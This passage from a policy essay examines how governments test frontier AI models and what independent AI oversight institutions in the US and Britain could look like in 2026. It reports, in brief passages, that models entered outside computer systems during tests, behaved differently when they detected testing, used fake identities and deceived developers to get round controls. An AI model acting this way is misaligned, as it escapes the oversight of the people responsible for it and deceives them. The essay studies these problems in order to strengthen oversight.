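5. The testers send their findings to the company, which can correct errors and repair weak safeguards. They may then publish a summary that leaves out details an attacker could use.

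The first four steps resemble the common task method, but the testers also have to decide how hard to push the model. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 30%, an attacker who can make five attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The average success rate therefore understates the danger when a failed attack has little consequence for the attacker, and overstates it when the first failure would alert the defenders.

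Officials cannot block a model's release even if its test results are alarming, but they can warn the company, tell ministers and the security services, help defenders prepare, or refuse to buy the model.

### What the testers found in 2026

The British institute published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, within a week of Anthropic's announcement that it would restrict access to the model. The model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had solved a task at that level before April 2025.

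The institute also ran the model on The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to complete control, which the institute estimates would take a human professional about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

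The range had no active defenders, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended network. The result was still a serious warning, because many small organisations do not have well-defended networks.

Later that month, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same attack in two of ten attempts. It solved about 71% of expert tasks, compared with 69% for Mythos Preview. Neither difference is large enough to rank the two models, since three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But GPT-5.5's result did show that more than one company's models had this ability, so restricting access to one model could only give defenders some extra time.

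In May, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It needed no agreement with the Chinese company, which had released the model's weights for anyone to download. CAISI tested the model on cyber skills, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and some of the tests used questions that were not public. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones, a larger gap than DeepSeek's own published scores had suggested. CAISI works for an administration that wants American models to win, but its estimate is close to the average gap of about seven months that the research group Epoch AI had found earlier.

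None of these evaluations stopped a release. Anthropic had decided to restrict Mythos Preview before the British results came out, and people had already downloaded DeepSeek's model. The cyber results mainly gave officials a measurement from someone other than the seller, at a time when a company's warnings about its own product could be mistaken for advertising. The British institute has also found that models sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

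### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. According to TechTarget, observers expected it to focus on models with hacking abilities like those of Mythos.

The text the White House issued gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarks were to include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models cross it. Under the framework, developers may ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early, such as operators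 of critical infrastructure.

The government's early access can start no more than 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners. The public may get the model much later, or never. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, reports that some in the industry had wanted 14 days instead of the 90 in the May draft.

The deadlines in the order bind agencies, not developers. The order also rules out reading the relevant section as authority for a compulsory licence or government clearance before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. It requires little of them, which helps explain their support.

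Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes that it creates a substantial review system. TechTarget questions whether companies that want federal contracts can really refuse. The worry is reasonable after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that technology companies were offering ideas so that they would keep getting federal contracts. Still, a company that refuses may risk losing business but does not break the law, so it can weigh that risk against the harm from a delay.

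The order does not name CAISI, although CAISI had tested frontier models for longer than any other civilian part of the government. The lead departments must consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director. According to BGR, the May draft had left Commerce out, and this consulting role was added later.

The NSA has good reasons to lead on cyber tests, since its staff know how real attacks work and a published benchmark would help attackers and let developers train on the answers. But the Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake, and that there are no public criteria for trusted partners. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory,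 check the assessments, and that NIST publish the criteria. Such centres would be a useful check on the developers, from whom they take no money, but a weaker one on the NSA, because many of them depend on Pentagon contracts.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

During the summer, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had entered outside computer systems during tests. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed that a company with frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

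- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including its cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from entering other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all the others

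This is how banks and listed companies commonly organise their audits, and it is more specific than the 2023 promise of external testing. But every layer is either part of the company or works under an arrangement with it. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that the companies should police themselves. It creates no legal duty but leaves open the possibility of its terms becoming law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". By early November the administration had not said how it would check what the companies did.

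Days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It will consult a range of groups, including consumers, religious organisations and AI companies (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). The Force is supposed to put the accord into practice, and Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

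Clayton knows that model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the self-regulatory body for American brokers. That body can fine brokers or expel them from the business, and the commission can overrule it. Without a statute, an AI version would depend on companies agreeing to accept its penalties.

### Who does CAISI answer to?

CAISI was poorly placed to help with any of this. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has since run the centre as acting director. By August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its safety evaluations. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

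In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to the people making decisions on AI.

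On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who wanted to stay anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about CAISI. It said that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers, and that he would ensure continued American leadership.

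Critics fear that political appointees could soften or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others told the Associated Press that a centre closer to the president might gain influence and money. Both could happen. CAISI has never been strongly independent, since it is part of a department whose secretary the president can dismiss at will. But if a finding is changed before publication, informal reporting makes it hard for Congress to learn who changed it.

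There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result. It is more worrying that the evaluations stopped appearing before the October plan, while the centre was still formally under Commerce. If CAISI published its methods and scores on a fixed schedule, outsiders would have less reason to care which office its staff reported to.

### How independent is the British institute?

The British institute has no legal protection from ministers either. Its staff started out as civil servants in DSIT, which also had the job of attracting AI companies to Britain. The government renamed the institute in February 2025 and on the same day announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services. It was therefore courting a company whose models its own staff tested. Ministers had also just narrowed the institute's subject matter, much as Lutnick did with CAISI four months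 later.

In practice the British body has had more freedom. It publishes evaluations under its own name, including awkward findings, such as that its staff could get past the safeguards of every model they had tried. It has a much larger budget, so it can build its own test environments instead of relying on companies' tests, and most of its technical leaders have stayed long enough to finish their work. Britain has no frontier developer on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic, so a bad result is less likely to hurt a leading British company, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

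These advantages depend on habit and ministers' goodwill. When Burnham dissolved DSIT, the institute lost its parent department, and it had no statute setting out its tasks or guaranteeing its right to publish. It also relies on foreign companies for early access to their models, which gives it a reason to be tactful when it reports on them.

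## What this expertise could contribute to long-term governance of AI

DARPA, GDS and the testing bodies have mostly dealt with the AI available at the time. Long-term governance means building institutions that can keep AI under legitimate control as it matches and then exceeds human ability. Control is legitimate when the people who exercise it answer to elected governments and the courts. Governance would fail if AI systems escaped control or if a company or an official used them to escape legal accountability.

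### What early career advisers hoped for

Around 2017 Miles Brundage, a researcher at Oxford, wrote *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice. He advised people who worried about such outcomes on where to work. He estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work concerned the highly capable systems of the future, and thought such work might fit at DARPA and IARPA, among other places in government. He also listed the Office of Naval Research and the US Digital Service as agencies where one person could influence what the government funded or built.

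He gave this advice partly because he thought people who worked on drones or driverless cars would learn how government operates and could later apply some of the same tools to more powerful AI. He expected most decisions about drones or driverless cars themselves to have no lasting effect. He also warned that the people working on them could do harm, for instance by promoting AI as a strategic advantage and so encouraging an arms race.

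The results have been mixed. The US Digital Service lost much of its staff in 2025. IARPA did better, through its research on tampered models and through its former director, Jason Matheny, who founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, AI policy was still a niche topic then, but the centre's researchers were already studying export controls and cybersecurity, and they later testified to Congress. Matheny later worked in the Biden White House. However, 80,000 Hours recommends such careers and chose this success story itself, and nobody has published a count of the people who took its advice and achieved little.

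Newer guides put more weight on power and its risks. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* argues that policies are often harder to carry out than to devise, and warns of low job security and high turnover. *The US AI policy landscape* recommends institutions with real formal or informal power, and advises readers to prepare for unpredictable political opportunities.

### Measuring abilities beyond our own

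Government testers have evaluated speech recognisers, trojan detectors and hacking agents using hidden tests and agreed scores, a method that is useful however capable a model is. Brundage had asked how likely AI was to find software flaws more cheaply and skilfully than people, and what signs would show it coming. The AI Cyber Challenge and the British institute's simulated networks have since produced figures on this. Government testers can also catch misbehaviour. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, cites a British institute report on an Anthropic model that took on "multiple fake identities".

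But for the speech tests, a person could listen to each recording and write down the right answer. Later testers may not have this advantage. If a model designs a defence for the national grid that no engineer fully understands, nobody can write down a right answer to check it against.

It also takes far more evidence to show that a rare failure will not happen than to show that a model has some ability. If a model fails each independent test with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this at 5% gives roughly:

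*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 300 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. These calculations also assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and the British institute has already found exceptions.

Some superhuman work is easy to check, however. Testers can see whether an attack has broken into a computer system, and a small program can verify a proof that no person could have found. Officials can also collect reports of failures in everyday use, which provides an enormous number of trials. Skill at measurement will probably carry over well to finding out what a model can do, but it will help much less in predicting how the model behaves when it detects that it is not being monitored.

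### What a customer can demand

In the early 1960s the US government bought nearly every integrated circuit that American companies made, so the industry built to its requirements. The hope is that terms in government AI contracts will spread in a similar way. For example, a company that sets up a system to report serious failures to GSA within seven days might find it simplest to offer the same service to every customer.

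The difficulty is that the government is now a small customer. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion. If the Pentagon had spent up to the ceiling, its share of that revenue would have been:

$25 million / $17 billion ≈ 0.15%

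Anthropic took in as much revenue as the entire two-year ceiling about every 26 hours. A year earlier, $25 million would have been 1.8% of its quarterly revenue of $1.4 billion. The Pentagon's weight as a customer therefore fell by more than 90% in a year, simply because the company grew. Licences at $35 a month for all 3.5 million people with access through GSA would bring a single supplier about $1.5 billion a year, or roughly 2% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

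A government contract can benefit a company beyond the revenue, since approval for classified work may reassure customers such as banks or hospitals. But Anthropic gave up its Pentagon business rather than accept the "any lawful use" term, and these figures help explain how it could afford to.

### Where governments get their leverage

Governments can impose much larger costs on AI developers through law than by refusing to buy from them. If the Pentagon's supply chain label led other customers to withdraw 1% of Anthropic's business, the company would lose $170 million a quarter, almost seven times the most the Pentagon could have paid it. Governments also control chip exports and permits for power lines, and can make developers liable for damage. Courts can restrain officials who misuse these powers, as in the California ruling, but that takes months.

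Officials can also offer help that companies cannot buy. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* describes a clearinghouse required by Trump's June 2026 order. Through it, the Treasury, the NSA and two cybersecurity offices are to coordinate with AI developers and infrastructure operators to find and repair software flaws. A developer whose model finds thousands of flaws has good reason to take part, because it can't fix the ones in the country's water systems by itself.

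Political pressure can influence AI companies even without a statute. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in the same month that company heads signed the White House accord. The Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The accord creates no legal duty, but companies that want export licences and a say in future laws have reason to meet the deadline.

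Informed buyers contribute more by knowing what to ask for than through their budgets. An official who has had to work out which failures a supplier left out of its reported success rate can write a requirement that an auditor can check, though it usually takes some other power to make the supplier accept it.

### Paying for neglected research

Governments can no longer steer AI with public money as they did in the 1960s. The White House's $2.8 billion request for AI research in fiscal 2026 equals about 15 days of Anthropic's revenue. But a small grant can still matter on a problem that few people study, especially if it pays for a test or dataset that everyone can use.

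Measuring AI progress and human oversight may soon become urgent. The proposed SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep people meaningfully involved in AI research. To enforce this, an inspector would have to measure how much more capable this month's model is than last month's, and how much of the work in between people actually supervised. No agreed measure exists for either. Companies have little reason to develop measures that would restrict them, but a research agency could start developing them now for a few million dollars.

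The usual worry about such funding is that the funder's mission distorts the research. The Pentagon wants AI it can use in war, so a method that makes a model more dependable could also lead commanders to put the model in more weapons. Brundage's warning about arms races applies here. Publishing the results helps, because hospitals and civilian regulators can use the same methods, and a civilian funder such as the National Science Foundation can support work the Pentagon does not want. Public money looks most useful for shared tests and inspection methods, and least useful for research that needs as much computing power as the companies have.

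### People who move between agencies and laboratories

Some of what officials need to know is not written down. Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI on making models do what people intend, then founded a nonprofit, and in 2024 joined what is now CAISI as its head of AI safety. He could tell colleagues how a developer trains and tests a model in practice, including where it might cut corners. People also carry knowledge from government to developers; Brundage, for example, spent six years at OpenAI.

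The movement of staff between government and AI companies creates conflicts of interest. A tester who hopes to work for a company may soften findings about it, and one who has just left may miss the same problems the company misses. Rules can bar staff from testing a former employer's models, but there are only about five leading American developers, so each person barred from testing one developer's models is excluded from about a fifth of the work.

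Politics can also block the movement. In April 2026, the Commerce Department replaced CAISI's director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) noted that Anthropic was at odds with the administration, although the NSA was reportedly using its Mythos model. The director's successor, Chris Fall, has since left, as has Christiano. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of one of the bills in Congress, describes a pattern of resource and talent shortages at CAISI.

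DARPA has coped for decades with programme managers leaving after a few years, because the office and its budget remain and a successor knows what the job is. Moving people between agencies and companies seems worthwhile when the agency is that stable. CAISI's staff left while its place in government was uncertain, so it probably lost much of what they knew.

### One agency as customer, promoter and judge

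Some agencies now have roles that conflict. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), in October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, to set up a system for reporting AI incidents. Companies would be reporting embarrassing failures to a system designed by one of their customers. Michael might also prefer to keep quiet about faults in a product that troops rely on. In his favour, the Pentagon uses these models heavily and will see some failures first.

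Secrecy makes such conflicts harder to detect. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence leads the Force. The NSA's tests of cyber abilities are classified, so outside scientists can't check them. A second laboratory with security clearance could repeat a sample of the tests and report any disagreement to Congress.

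Political direction is harder to deal with, because elected leaders are entitled to change policy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts the Biden administration's focus on the risks of AI with Trump's focus on winning a race with China. Priorities can also change within weeks. According to Lau and colleagues, Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" in September 2026, then signed the accord on AI safety on the 29th. A president can reasonably decide how much risk to accept, but if political appointees decide what testers may measure or publish, voters and Congress can't tell how much risk that is.

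A new government can also disband a technical team much faster than it can build one. GSA closed 18F with a single email, whereas the British institute took years to recruit a technical staff of similar size.

### How the United States separated nuclear promotion from regulation

The US Atomic Energy Commission had all these roles at once. It made nuclear weapons and, from 1954, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1970 and 1971, its contractors in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model of a reactor core, and the cooling water did not reach the core. The official historians J. Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock concluded that the commission acted hastily, to protect public confidence and avoid delays, when it should have admitted how uncertain the science was. At public hearings in 1972, some of its own experts voiced doubts about the safety rules.

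Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its other work to a body that later became part of the Department of Energy. The NRC has five commissioners who serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. It stations inspectors at each nuclear power plant and limits how long they stay, so that they don't become too close to the operator.

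Separation did not change attitudes immediately. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found traces of the old promotional outlook in the NRC. Supporters of nuclear power later complained that the regulator had become too slow and cautious. It authorised no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, though high costs and weak demand for electricity also discouraged companies from applying. Fixed terms do not guarantee independence either, since Trump dismissed commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025.

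An AI regulator would start with two disadvantages compared with the nuclear regulator. That regulator inherited a trained staff from the old commission because the government had invented the technology, whereas most people who understand frontier models work for the companies. Reactors also stay in one place and change slowly, while a developer can replace a model several times a year. The nuclear case supports separating the promotion of a technology from its safety regulation and placing inspectors on site, but it is a poor guide to how quickly an AI regulator would have to work.

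### Comparing the remedies

Putting a testing body into law is the simplest protection against sudden closure. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would do this for CAISI and authorise its funding. A draft from the House Science Committee (2026) gives the commerce secretary 60 days to set up the centre. Another draft from the same month lets the secretary study whether it should become a separate agency. Such a law would give CAISI legal status but little independence, because the secretary would still be in charge. Fixed terms for its head and a duty to publish would protect its findings better.

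Separating testers from buyers would deal with Michael's conflict directly. The Pentagon still has to test what it buys, since only its staff know which mistakes matter in a command centre. A separate body could judge whether a model endangers the public, but it and the Pentagon would compete for the same few specialists.

Longer tenure can make up for some of that shortage. The size of a stable team is roughly:

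staff = people hired per year × average years they stay

An agency that can hire 12 good specialists a year and keeps each for two years will have 24. If better pay or job security persuades them to stay for four years, it will have 48 without hiring more people each year. Experience with older AI models goes out of date quickly, so four or five years with the option to return may work better than a job for life.

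Shared test facilities would save agencies from each building their own. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, describes a bill that would provide cloud computing and secure test environments for researchers and small businesses, and set technical standards for federal AI purchases. A single leak would make a shared test unreliable for every agency, so each would need to keep some private tests.

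These remedies work better together. A law can't stop a team's best people from leaving for higher salaries, and well-paid testers can't do much if a minister can suppress their reports. If only one were possible, a statutory duty to publish would probably be the best choice, because it costs little and makes interference visible.

### The 2026 bills in Congress

None of the three main bills to regulate frontier AI had become law by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

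| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before each release | Government safety standards, and tests before even internal use |

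Schiff argued for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). Private verifiers could expand quickly and pay market salaries. But if developers choose and pay them, a strict verifier may lose business to a lenient one, so the regulator needs enough expertise to check their work. The original FRONTIER Act of July would give this job to a new under secretary, who would license and oversee the verifiers and receive reports of incidents, including cases where a model deceived its developer to get round controls (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The reports would then go to someone who does not buy AI for the military. But the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, so the office would have little protection from political pressure.

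The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a different proposal, notes that only about five frontier laboratories exist, so government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry. It adds that testing before release is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. CAISI's current budget is $10 million, or about $2 million per laboratory if it spent nothing on other work.

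Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would work inside the companies, much as nuclear inspectors work at power plants. They would see models before the companies used them internally, which matters because several of the incidents in 2026 happened during companies' own tests. Evaluators might also come to see problems as the company does, so Congress could borrow the NRC's practice of rotating inspectors. The bill would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It also includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, as Maloy is a Republican.

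Legislators without their own experts tend to rely on industry experts. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls a draft bill circulated by Anthropic much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and argues that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. Officials who have tested models themselves could tell Congress whether such a draft would work. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has also published principles for a law.

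The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. In less time than that, models went from failing all of the British institute's expert-level hacking tasks to solving most of them. The delay would at least give CAISI time to recruit evaluators, if Congress provided the money when it passed the law.
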